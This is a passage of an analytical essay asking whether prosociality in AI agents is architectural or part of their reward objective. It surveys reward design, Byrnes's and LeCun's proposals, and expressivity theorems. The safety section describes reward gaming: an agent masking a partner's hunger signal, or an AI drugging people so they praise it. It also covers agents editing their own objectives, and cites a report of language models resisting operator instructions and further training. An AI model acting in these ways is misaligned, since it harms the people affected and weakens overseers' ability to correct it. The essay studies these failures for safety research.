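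A controller like this could catch some bad plans, but it depends on prosocial drives that measure the right thing, and Byrnes says those are missing. The same reply suggests adding parts to the critic to check whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinion on these matters counted.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the proposer of the Altruism Controller also questioned the division between fixed and trainable parts, calling mutability a spectrum. On this view, "immutable" modules learn very slowly, because engineers revise them between versions of a system. A designer could also slow the world model's learning, so that the modules that read it and the people who supervise it have time to keep up. This would ease the problem of changing representations, but the agent would learn about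 the world slowly.

### Social instincts as part of the brain and as reward

Byrnes has since widened his criticism to the whole field. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he groups LeCun's intrinsic cost with other researchers' brief proposals for reward functions. He points out that the reward function is a small part of the code but strongly affects what a program learns. For example, a program that receives +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing learns to win, but it learns to lose if the signs are swapped.

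Byrnes thinks the human brain has a reward function too, located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view as a division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The steering subsystem is mostly hard-wired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns. If this is right, a social instinct such as compassion is both an innate part of the brain's architecture and a term in its reward function. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain performs reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

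Some rewards are possible only if the agent has a suitable architecture. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) separates rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world from rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. It puts human social instincts in the second group, since people can feel sympathy for a friend who is far away.

Byrnes uses spiders as an example. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but they can't directly build one that detects the belief that a spider is nearby. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could close their eyes and would soon learn not to mind a spider they can't see. Byrnes suggests that the brain has learned predictors that feed into the reward signal, so that the thought of a spider is unpleasant too.

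The same reasoning applies to empathy. An agent that dislikes its own pain might at first dislike the sight of another agent's pain because the two look alike. But no penalty follows when the other agent is hurt, so the first would learn to tell the two apart. Lasting concern for others needs a reward signal of its own, or something like the self-other overlap loss.

A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts needs a component that can read them. One can still write such a drive as a reward function, but its inputs would have to include the agent's internal state, not only events in the environment.

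Byrnes's latest work tries to specify the contents. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) takes two human drives as a starting point for what he calls the "reward function slot" in an agent's code:

- **Sympathy Reward** is positive when the agent thinks that a friend feels pleasure and negative when it thinks that a friend feels displeasure.
- **Approval Reward** works in the same way when the friend is thinking about the agent, and in humans it leads to pride and a wish to follow norms.

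Byrnes would leave out the versions of these drives that people have toward enemies, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. He also expects problems with the two drives he keeps. Humans seem to recognise whom to care about through innate responses to faces, speech and ways of moving, but these responses leave borderline cases, such as flies. An AI with similar cues might ignore people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes is also unsure whether a drive for approval would restrain an agent so powerful that nobody could catch it misbehaving.

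### Reward networks shaped by evolution

Natural selection produced animals' drives. Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues (2019) simulated this process in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, using Clean Up and a harvesting game. Each agent learned a policy by reinforcement during its lifetime. It also had a small reward network that turned information about how all the agents were doing into an intrinsic reward. This network stayed fixed while the agent learned, and changed only through an evolutionary algorithm that copied the weights of successful networks with small random alterations.

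The reward networks evolved differently depending on how the algorithm measured success. When each agent had its own network and random partners, and was evaluated by its own score, the networks tended to evolve selfishly and added little or nothing to the group's total. When the agents in a group shared one network, evaluated by the group's total score, they learned to cooperate about as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion. Separate networks also succeeded if cooperative agents mostly met one another.

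Like LeCun's intrinsic cost, the evolved network stays fixed while an agent learns, but the evolutionary algorithm can adjust its weights. In the shared version, the algorithm adjusts them to maximize the group's total return, so the design contains a team reward one level above the agents.

### What hard-wiring changes

Designs that are equivalent to a reward can still differ in who can change the objective, when they can change it, and whether the agent uses it to choose actions.

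| Design | What changes the objective | When | What the agent uses to choose an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient learner | The designer | Between training runs | Its policy |
| Evolved reward network | The evolutionary algorithm | Between generations | Its policy |
| LeCun's agent, planning | The designer for the drives, the configurator for their weights | Between versions for the drives, during operation for the weights | The intrinsic cost and the critic |
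| LeCun's agent, using a practised skill | As above | As above | Its policy |

The configurator weakens LeCun's claim that the objective is immutable. In the food example, the agent passes the food only if the Partner's hunger has more than a third of the weight of its own hunger. If the configurator lowers the Partner's weight to 0.2, eating has a cost of 0.6 and passing still has a cost of 1, so the agent eats, even though both drives are exactly as the designer wrote them. To hard-wire empathy, a designer would also have to limit how the configurator can change the weight given to the Partner's hunger. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and does not specify how it would choose subgoals.

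A separate cost module matters when somebody changes the objective. If the designer deleted the Partner's hunger from the intrinsic cost, planning would immediately stop taking it into account directly, as in Sanyal's agent. The critic would keep predicting costs from the Partner's hunger until it learned otherwise. A practised skill would also survive, as in Yoshida and Man's Possessor. A designer could also add a drive, and it would affect the next plan before the agent had learned a new policy.

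Even an agent with a fixed objective does not always plan according to it. Byrnes points out that complex plans usually rely on the learned value function. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Some people with alcoholism take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. The fixed reward corrects the value function only after the person has acted. LeCun's planner follows its fixed objective more strictly because it applies the intrinsic cost to every state it predicts, but it is limited by how far ahead it looks and how accurate its world model is.

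The agent itself may also be able to change the objective. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton asked whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The Altruism Controller's proposer had already conceded that a robot might tamper with everything, including the "immutable" intrinsic cost. Putting a drive in its own module does not prevent this unless the designer also denies the agent write access to that module, and the designer could do the same for an ordinary reward function.

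## What would justify calling prosociality architectural

A designer can lock concern for others inside a separate module, or lock an ordinary reward function just as tightly. Whether the resulting prosociality is architectural depends on what we mean by "architectural". There are at least six possible tests. None works alone, but parts of several can be combined into a usable test.

### Location in the code

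The simplest test, whether the designer put the prosocial term outside the reward function, fails because a programmer can write the same coupling inside or outside it. For Yoshida and Man's coupling, the programmer could add half of the Partner's hunger to the Possessor's in the module that simulates the Possessor's body. The programmer could instead leave the body alone and add half of the fall in the Partner's hunger to the reward, or leave both alone and add half of the Partner's return to the Possessor's just before the policy and critic learn from it. The learning rule receives the same numbers in all three programs, so the agents learn the same behaviour.

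Wiewiora proved something similar about starting values: a designer can replace them with a reward bonus without changing any of the agent's corrections. Where a designer puts something in the program matters to whoever has to edit it, but it does not show what kind of prosociality the program produces.

### Whether some reward would do the same

A stricter test calls a design architectural only if no reward function could replace it. This sounds demanding, but some reward nearly always can.

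Take an agent in a single state that gives each action a a score θₐ and chooses by the softmax rule, so that action a has probability πₐ = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b). If action a pays rₐ, the average reward is r̄ = Σ π_b r_b. The policy gradient changes the score of action a in proportion to

πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

Now let a designer choose any update at all, made of one number vₐ for each action, with the numbers summing to zero. The designer may have derived it from a coupling, an auxiliary loss or nothing in particular. Pay the agent

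rₐ = vₐ/πₐ.

The average reward is then r̄ = Σ π_b · v_b/π_b = Σ v_b = 0, so the policy gradient for action a is πₐ · vₐ/πₐ = vₐ, which is the designer's update. Requiring the numbers to sum to zero doesn't rule out any change to the policy, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The formula never divides by zero, because softmax gives every action a positive probability.

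The same division by πₐ turned the status-quo loss into a bonus earlier. The proof extends to many states if the policy stores separate scores for each state and the designer credits each reward only to the action that earned it.

However, the reward may have to change as the agent learns. Suppose a learning rule raises the score for cooperating by 0.1 at every update and lowers the score for defecting by 0.1, whatever happens in the game. These are the rewards that would produce the same update:

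| Probability of cooperating | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −1.00 |

No fixed pair of rewards fits all three rows. With two actions, the policy gradient for cooperating simplifies to π_C π_D (r_C − r_D), so a fixed pair can fit only if dividing the update by π_C π_D always gives the same number. For the rule above, the result is 0.4 in the middle row and 1.11 in the other two. For an agent that gives weight w to its partner's payoff in the running prisoner's dilemma example, the result is −1 + 2w at every probability of cooperating.

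Fixed rewards can still produce the same final behaviour as the constant push, because the agent eventually learns to cooperate under any pair that rewards cooperation more. *Reward-equivalent* therefore has at least three meanings: a reward can match one update, the whole course of learning, or only the final behaviour.

The proof does not cover the self-other overlap loss, because that loss can fall without any change in behaviour. Even so, the policy produced by training on it is optimal for some reward. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs such a reward by assigning +1 to that action and −1 to any other.

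### Reading a reward off behaviour

The recipe works equally well for a kind agent, a cruel one and one with a broken motor, so we learn little about an agent by finding a reward that fits its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a stronger result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as produced by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof defines a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward.

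A Possessor that passes food could therefore have a good planner and a reward for feeding the Partner. It could also have a reward for starving the Partner and a planner that reliably picks the worst action under that reward. Or it could have a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always passes food.

The simplest explanation of an agent's behavior may not be the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces each pair of planner and reward. The pair with zero reward is close to the shortest possible because it needs little beyond the policy itself. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity also cannot separate a kind agent from a cruel, incompetent one. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help while its planner is unknown.

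They studied human preferences, and nobody has written down the planner humans use. But for most of the agents considered so far, the designer wrote the learning rule or planner and can read it. That removes much of the ambiguity about which quantity training or planning increases, though not about what goals a large network might pursue internally after training.

### Goals that no reward captures

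Some goals are also impossible to express with the usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of policies, no Markov reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. In a social version, an agent moves back and forth between two orchards, and in each it either picks the apples or leaves them for the neighbours. The designer wants it to pick in one orchard and leave the apples in the other, and doesn't mind which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then picking and leaving must both be optimal in each orchard, because one policy picks there and the other leaves the apples. A policy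 that picks in both orchards therefore uses only optimal actions, so it is also optimal, even though it leaves nothing for the neighbours.

Such goals are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, some of the sets had no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Their results concern which policies are optimal under a reward, not how an agent learns.

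Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from one event to the next, can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
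- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor for that event.

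The orchard goal breaks the last axiom, because what the agent should do in the second orchard depends on what it did in the first. Letting the reward depend on the earlier choice solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues point out that if a reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough. The reward for each event is then how much the event improves the history so far.

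Memory does not rescue every goal. Suppose an agent should earn as much as it can, provided that its partner does not lose on average. Consider three options:

| Option | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is better than B, because B makes the partner lose. If a coin toss replaces the chosen option with C half the time, choosing A gives the agent 0.5 and the partner 0.5 on average. Choosing B gives the agent 1.5 and the partner 0, which the rule allows, so B is now better than A, and this violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can also violate continuity. The guardrails LeCun proposes could be goals of this sort if they limit average harm, so a large penalty reliably reproduces the effect of a strict guardrail only when outcomes are certain.

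A designer who considers two values impossible to compare, such as justice and mercy, rejects completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing a goal as a reward already rules out incomparable values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds two kinds of task that such rewards can fail to capture: tasks sensitive to risk and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Always leaving a partner a way out would be a modal task.

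The second test still fails, because a goal can be impossible to write as a reward without being architectural. The rule about the partner's average loss has no reward function, yet it is plainly a goal about somebody else's welfare, and an agent that plans by it has a prosocial motive.

### Rewards that predict and rewards that copy

If someone has to rewrite a reward for every policy, the reward only restates the policy. To explain an agent's behaviour, a reward must predict what the agent does in cases that weren't used to construct it.

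Two different rewards could explain the Possessor's behavior in the food-sharing task. One gives +1 whenever the Possessor passes food, and the other is the Possessor's own fall in hunger plus half of the Partner's. We can test which is right by changing the task so that food spoils on its way through the mesh, then retraining the Possessor with the same reward. It will keep passing food if the first reward is right and stop if the second is. The second reward also needs only one social parameter, the weight of 0.5, however many situations the agent can be in, while the first needs an entry for each situation.

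Simplicity and transfer therefore help once we know, or nearly know, how the agent turns rewards into actions. For example, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) model agents that each have their own reward function and an altruism level, the weight they give to the average reward of the others. Agents choose better actions with higher probability. An observer who watches a single group can recover the agents' own rewards only up to an unknown potential, as in potential-based shaping, even if the observer already knows everyone's altruism level. But if each agent plays in two groups that behave differently enough, the observer can recover the altruism levels exactly and the agents' own rewards up to a constant.

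They tested a practical version of the method in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work each shift. The table gives the errors when the method was given demonstrations from all three pairings or from only one, with the same total number of demonstrations. Random guessing would have an error of 1.

| Error in estimating | Three pairings | One pairing |
|---|---|---|
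| Altruism | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Own rewards | 0.016 | 0.225 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the estimates to build partners with altruism levels far outside the range they had observed. These partners behaved almost exactly like partners built from the true rewards. A rival method that had not separated the two quantities produced "altruistic" partners that sometimes made the chefs worse off. The experiment shows that a claim about an agent's social preference can be tested. It does not show that the method works on people, because the chefs were simulated agents that fitted the model of altruism.

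### Whether the equilibria change

Another test is whether the design changes the game's equilibria. Potential-based shaping leaves them unchanged, while a strong enough social preference means that mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. One might call the first kind of design architectural and the second a change of objective.

This test fails in the stag hunt, where the same social preference leaves both equilibria in place. The test would therefore classify the same term in the same agent as architectural in one game and as an objective in another. It also fails in the other direction, because letting agents observe how similar they are adds cooperative equilibria without giving any of them a social preference.

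The equilibria show whether cooperation can last when selfish agents keep learning. This is useful to know about any design, but it does not show what produced the cooperation.

### Whether behaviour follows others' welfare

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that gets closer to motive. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on three squares, with cheese that is usually on the right. If somebody moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. A stone that happens to fit a pipe perfectly reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

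An experimenter can also test whether an agent values something for its own sake or as a means. The experimenter cuts every effect a variable has on anything else, then changes how the variable behaves. If the agent still adapts to the change, it values the variable directly. The mouse's position fails this test because the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

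In the food-sharing task, the Partner's hunger has no effect on the Possessor's own energy. Spoiling the passed food changes only what passing does for the Partner, so a coupled Possessor that stops passing after retraining must directly value relieving the Partner's hunger. By contrast, a selfish learner cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner because of how the partner responds. If the partner's response no longer depends on how the learner treats it, the learner learns to defect, however badly the partner fares.

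The answer depends on whether training continues. Kenton and colleagues note that a finished policy usually does not adapt, but the policy and its training process together do. A frozen Possessor would pass spoiled food indefinitely, but Sanyal's planner would stop as soon as its world model included the spoilage.

Looking at parts of an agent separately can mislead, too. In another example, Kenton and colleagues split a learner into an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict rewards accurately. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the system appears to have no incentive to influence the world, although as a whole it does. The SRA agents of Mohamed and colleagues could be misread in the same way, because only their complete learning process adapts to what happens to others. If cooperation stopped benefiting the partner in the one-step prisoner's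 dilemma, their average update would fall from −1 + 2w to −1.

The method assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, but learners often don't. A pair of agents stuck foraging might not switch to hunting even if the rewards for hunting improve. So adapting is stronger evidence for a motive than failing to adapt is against one. The absence of a prosocial motive also can't by itself make behaviour architectural, because inanimate objects such as stones lack one too.

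### A test from cognitive science

Psychologists faced a related problem when they tried to separate the mind's fixed equipment, or functional architecture, from the thoughts that run on it. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, proposed that a function belongs to the architecture only if goals, beliefs and inferences cannot influence it, a property he called cognitive impenetrability. The usual example is a visual illusion in which two lines can still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

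An impenetrable function can still use outside information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* distinguishes impenetrability from informational encapsulation, which implies impenetrability but is not implied by it. Sanyal's coupling uses the agent's estimate of its partner's energy, so its output changes with the agent's beliefs. But the rule that combines the two agents' distress, including its weight λ, stays the same whatever the agent believes or wants.

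By this standard, Albarracin and colleagues were right to call their fixed λ architectural, and LeCun was right to describe built-in drives the same way. However, a configurator that lowers the weight on empathy to suit the current task would make the agent's empathy penetrable. Human sympathy also seems penetrable, since people feel less of it for someone they believe is an enemy.

An ordinary fixed reward function also passes Pylyshyn's test, which separates fixed parts from changeable ones. For example, nothing a PPO agent learns changes the rule that eating an apple gives a reward of 1. A reward for others' welfare can be fixed in the same way, so the test doesn't distinguish prosocial architecture from reward design.

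Two ideas from Pylyshyn's 1984 book are still useful. The chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* states that "Primitiveness is a theory-relative notion", so anyone who calls something fixed has to say what it is fixed relative to. The second idea is to vary the agent's goals and see what stays the same. For prosociality, the test should track behaviour rather than a number in the code, because an agent may have a constant λ of 0.25 and still help only when it gives up little by doing so.

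### How quickly the trait can change

The Altruism Controller proposal treats mutability as a spectrum and suggests a last test. Perhaps architecture is whatever changes more slowly than the agent learns. Memory changes within an episode, weights change over many episodes, and a designer changes the program between versions.

Under this test, a fixed reward function again counts as architecture. The result also depends on which learning process is considered. In the experiments of Wang, Hughes and colleagues, the evolved reward network is part of the architecture for an agent, but the evolutionary algorithm learns it. Anyone making a claim about architecture therefore has to name the learning process they mean.

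### A criterion in two parts

The usable pieces fit together into a criterion, which is a proposal and not an established definition. *Relative to a declared training setup, prosociality is architectural to the degree that nothing the agent is trained or plans to improve depends on others' welfare, and that the behaviour persists across a declared range of own-reward functions.*

The setup consists of the environment, the training partners, the learning rule or planner, and when training stops. An own-reward function assigns rewards based on what happens to the agent itself.

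One can check the first part by changing only how well the partners fare, while keeping everything that happens to the agent the same, including its partners' behaviour. If this changes any quantity that the agent is trained to optimise or optimises when planning, the prosociality is at least partly an objective. Keeping the partners' behaviour fixed matters for LOLA because a LOLA agent needs its partner's payoffs to predict how the partner will learn, but uses the prediction only to raise its own payoff.

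The second part asks how much of the declared range the behaviour survives. Let cooperation cost the cooperating player c and give the other player 2, so that the running prisoner's dilemma has c = 1. Three very different designs can sustain cooperation over similar ranges:

| Design | Condition for cooperation |
|---|---|
| Social preference with weight w, one round | c below 2w |
| Expecting to be matched with probability m, one round | c below 2m |
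| Two tit-for-tat players with discount factor γ, repeated game | c no higher than 2γ |

The last condition comes from comparing steady cooperation, which is worth (2 − c)/(1 − γ), with defecting for good, which brings 2 once and nothing afterwards. Meeting it means that cooperation can last, but ordinary learners may still not find it. If w, m and γ are all 0.9, each design supports cooperation up to a cost of 1.8, which is 90% of the declared range from 0 to 2. Above 2, mutual cooperation makes both players worse off. Persistence alone therefore cannot distinguish the three designs, even though only the agent with the social preference has a partner's welfare in its objective.

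The next table applies the criterion to all the designs discussed so far. Few experiments varied the agents' own rewards, so many of the entries on persistence are inferred from how a design works.

| Design | Does anything trained or planned for depend on others' welfare? | Does the behaviour persist when own rewards change? | Architectural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, potentials, gifts | No | Only where cooperation is already an equilibrium | Partly |
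| Social preference in the reward | Yes | Until the agent's own stake is too large | No |
| Social preference in the update (SRA) | Yes | The same, in one-step games | No |
| Reward for influence | No | Untested, and influence can also harm | Weakly |
| Coupled needs, or a fixed λ | Yes | Sanyal's agent stops when moving costs more energy | No |
| LOLA | No | Only where reciprocity pays | Partly |
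| Status-quo loss | No, in the matrix games | Only where mutual cooperation is stable | Partly |
| Self-other overlap | Not in the added loss | It outweighed one reward for deception | Perhaps strongly |
| Ordinary weight sharing | No | The agents defect in the one-shot dilemma | Nothing to classify |
| Shared weights, summed returns through both copies | Yes | While c is below 2 | No |
| Shared weights, one agent's return through both copies | No | While c is below 2 | Yes |
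| Superrational and embedded agents | No | While a match is likely enough | Partly |
| Memory and a mixed pool of partners | No | Only one set of payoffs tested | Perhaps partly |
| Small networks | No | Until the agent learns to aim | Weakly |
| Cost module, maternal instincts | Yes | While the social drives keep enough weight | No |
| Evolved reward network shared by a group | Yes, in what evolution selects for | Untested | No |

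Sanyal's coupling, the fixed λ and LeCun's hard-wired drives are the designs whose makers most readily call them architectural, but all three fail the first part. Most of the designs that pass it rely on reciprocity or on a link between one agent's choice and another's, and their agents stop cooperating when it no longer serves their own reward.

### Awkward verdicts

When two agents share weights and have the same payoffs, training on the team's total return and training on one agent's return lead to the same behaviour. Yet the criterion classifies the first as a social objective and the second as architecture.

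The verdicts are defensible, because the programs can favour different actions when the payoffs differ. In the earlier unequal game, agent 1 gains little from agent 2's cooperation. If that cooperation instead reduced agent 1's payoff by 2, the team's total would favour defection, while agent 2's return would still favour cooperation. The cooperation that looked benevolent was in agent 2's interest all along. It is still uncomfortable that the clearest "yes" in the table belongs to a method that would harm one agent to benefit the other.

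Self-other overlap is harder to defend as architectural prosociality. The loss overcame a reward for deception, which is the kind of persistence the second part of the criterion requires, but it may have done so only by making the blue agent ignore the red one. The criterion can be used to establish that the behaviour benefits others in the declared setup, but not whether its cause would benefit others elsewhere.

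The blue agent also fails the first part if it is applied literally. The blue agent is rewarded for trapping the red agent, so its complete objective does involve another's welfare, but with the wrong sign. Counting only dependence that favours the other agent would fix this. That makes sense for a criterion about prosociality, but someone must then decide what is good for the other agent, which is easy in a small simulation and much harder when the other agent is a person.

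The reward for influence passes the first part of the criterion because it measures how much an agent changes others' actions, whether or not they benefit. But it is still a reward, so "architectural" is a strange name for any help it produces. The criterion separates objectives about welfare from everything else, including rewards for other things.

### Care as an objective

A more serious objection is that the criterion excludes most of what people mean by care. A mother who feeds her baby because the baby is hungry is trying to improve the baby's welfare. If she learned that the food did the baby no good, she would try something else. We call her behaviour care because it is responsive in this way, but that responsiveness also makes her fail the first part of the criterion. Even if her disposition is innate, universal and impossible to unlearn, it doesn't count as architectural. Only reciprocity,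 habit, expecting others to choose alike and not having learned to aim still qualify.

Defenders of hard-wired drives could add that this departs from ordinary usage, in which an innate social instinct is part of the brain's architecture. Pylyshyn's test could support that usage, at least for drives that beliefs and goals don't alter.

The objection is right that the word "architectural" is misleading. It suggests something deeper and more dependable than a reward, but what this criterion counts as architectural is often shallower. However, if a built-in concern for others counts as architecture because it is fixed, then so does a fixed line of reward code that rewards the agent for others' welfare. Calling an agent's prosociality architectural would then no longer mean that it works without such a reward. The criterion preserves that meaning, but has the drawback of classifying care as an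 objective rather than as architecture.

A designer who dislikes the result can drop the word "architectural" and report separately whether others' welfare is part of the agent's objective and how high a cost the prosocial behavior can withstand. The tit-for-tat players above don't have others' welfare in their objective, and their cooperation can last up to a cost of 2γ. The mother does have it in hers, and she would keep feeding the baby at almost any cost to herself.

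## Does the distinction matter for safety

Two agents can cooperate equally well in every test even if only one has others' welfare in its objective. The difference could matter later, if an agent finds an easier way to satisfy its objective, meets new partners, goes through further training or gains the ability to modify itself. The opposing view is that a training objective is a poor guide to what an agent ends up doing, so safety researchers should study the disposition that training produces.

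### Gaming a signal of need

An objective that depends on others' welfare needs some measurement of that welfare, and changing the measurement may be easier than changing the welfare. In some of Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Possessor infers the Partner's hunger from its outward expression, using a learned decoder. Its drive is then

D = D_own + 0.5 · (decoded energy)²,

so its reward depends on how hungry the Partner looks.

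Suppose the Possessor could also put a mask on the Partner. In the corridor environment, feeding a Partner whose energy is −0.5 raises its energy to −0.4 and earns the Possessor a reward of 4.5. A mask that makes the decoder read 0 would earn 12.5 at once, as much as the five deliveries of food needed to raise the Partner's energy to 0. The masked Partner would starve after about 167 steps, and a well-fed Possessor would lose almost nothing when the episode ended.

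An agent that reads a partner's hunger from its expression might mask the expression instead of feeding the partner. This risk is an inference from the formula. Yoshida and Man did not test it, and their environment rules it out because a fixed network computes the Partner's expression from its energy, so the Possessor can improve the expression only by feeding the Partner. The risk depends on where the agent gets its information about the partner, not on where the designer puts the social term. It would be the same if the designer had written the decoded hunger into the reward function, but masking would achieve nothing if the simulation supplied the Partner's true energy.

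In his essay on LeCun's cost module, Byrnes describes an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they are so delirious that they thank it for leaving the drip on. The frozen network he imagines inside the module might score this scene 10 out of 10 for joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. Byrnes does not say that the AI would necessarily do this, but he expects some failure of this kind.

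In another of his examples, the AI likes watching films of happy people and starts making its own. It discovers that certain image textures cause the frozen network to give abnormally high scores, which makes the films extremely pleasing to the AI. A more accurate network would solve this second problem but not the first, where people really do look happy and praise the AI. LeCun's cost module is immutable, so its errors would also be permanent.

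### Cooperation without a welfare signal

Agents that cooperate only because their partners reciprocate have no measure of anyone else's welfare to game. They may still find unintended ways to earn their own reward, but the mask would not help them. Their weakness is that they have no reason to cooperate once it stops increasing their own reward.

Let cooperation cost an agent c and give its partner 2, as before. Suppose the partner punishes each defection in the next round with probability q and otherwise cooperates. A defection then saves the agent c now and costs it 2q on average a round later, so cooperation pays only if

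c ≤ 2γq.

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the partner has to punish at least 56% of defections for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the partner cannot retaliate, q is zero and no costly cooperation is worthwhile. An agent with a social preference of weight w would still cooperate with this partner at any cost below 2w.

A prosocial outcome without a prosocial motive is fragile because an unaltered agent can stop cooperating when its partner becomes weaker, slower or less observant. For example, Weis and colleagues' mutually extorting agents often defected against partners that did not reciprocate. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are kind only to gain someone's trust and turn on that person when the situation changes.

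The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which recent language models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. In these dilemmas, no later round allows retaliation. The result shows that capable models do not cooperate by default when defection has no consequences. Nobody had trained these models to cooperate through mutual pressure, so the result is not evidence that such training fails.

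*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), an older experiment with simple learners, removed the pressure directly. A planning agent learned to give the players of three games incentives to cooperate. The players usually reached mutual cooperation with the planner and never did without it. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers turned the planner off and trained the players for another 4,000. Whether cooperation lasted depended on the game. The running examples show how this can happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the incentives restores the gradient of −1, so the players learn to defect again. In the low-risk stag hunt, two players who already hunt more than three quarters of the time will keep hunting.

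The agents themselves may also change the environment. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that deploying AI systems changes the world they act in, so that it no longer matches the data they learned from. For instance, an agent that learned to reciprocate among equals might end up dealing mostly with people who are too slow to respond to it.

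A social preference does not depend on retaliation, but selfish partners can exploit it. The prosocial agents in Albarracin and colleagues' study kept cooperating with such partners at a loss, whereas a reciprocator would have stopped.

### Inspecting, removing and keeping a trait

Designs also differ in how easily someone can find and remove the source of the cooperation. Cutting the coupling immediately stops Sanyal's planner from helping, but a trained Possessor would keep passing food. Easy removal helps a designer who has specified the wrong kind of concern, but it equally helps anyone who prefers a selfish agent.

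An agent that can modify itself may have a preference about whether to keep a trait. In the earlier food example for LeCun's agent, eating has a total cost of 3, all from the Partner's hunger, and passing the food has a cost of 1. Suppose the agent could set the weight on the Partner's hunger to zero. If it judges this change by its present drives, it will predict that its later self would eat and leave the Partner hungry, at a cost of 3, so it will keep the weight and pass the food. If it only wants a low number from the cost module, it will set the weight to zero, eat, and have a cost of 0.

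Cooperation that comes from an inductive bias lacks this protection. If an agent in Gathering is peaceful only because its small network never learned to aim, it earns less reward than it could, and an agent that understood this would have a reason to learn. An agent that reciprocates has a reason to keep doing so, but only with partners who can respond in kind.

An agent that protects its concern for others would also protect a mistaken version of that concern. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem in language models. Their trained safety behaviour could be fragile under fine-tuning, yet on particular decisions the models could still resist a legitimate operator's instructions. Fine-tuning sometimes made this resistance worse. The evidence covers only behaviour, so the models may not have wanted to preserve anything. It does show that resistance to instructions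 and resistance to further training are separate properties.

### What training leaves behind

These arguments all assume that an agent pursues the objective its designer wrote. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents generally do not. In Turner's account, reward is a signal that strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press reinforces things like recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened its handling of rubbish, not a desire to press the button.

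Turner makes a similar argument about self-modification. A robot that wants rubbish in bins would foresee that pressing its own button could teach it to want button presses instead, and that less rubbish would then reach the bins. So it would not press the button. If this is right, an agent that has learned to care about its Partner's hunger would behave like the version of LeCun's agent that keeps its concern.

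Turner responds to the objection that training selects agents for earning reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, and that evolution selected organisms for reproductive success without making them pursue it as a goal. One commenter answered that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. The two positions are partly compatible, since a policy can earn a lot of reward without aiming at it. Turner also expects some agents to value reward weakly, as some people seem to.

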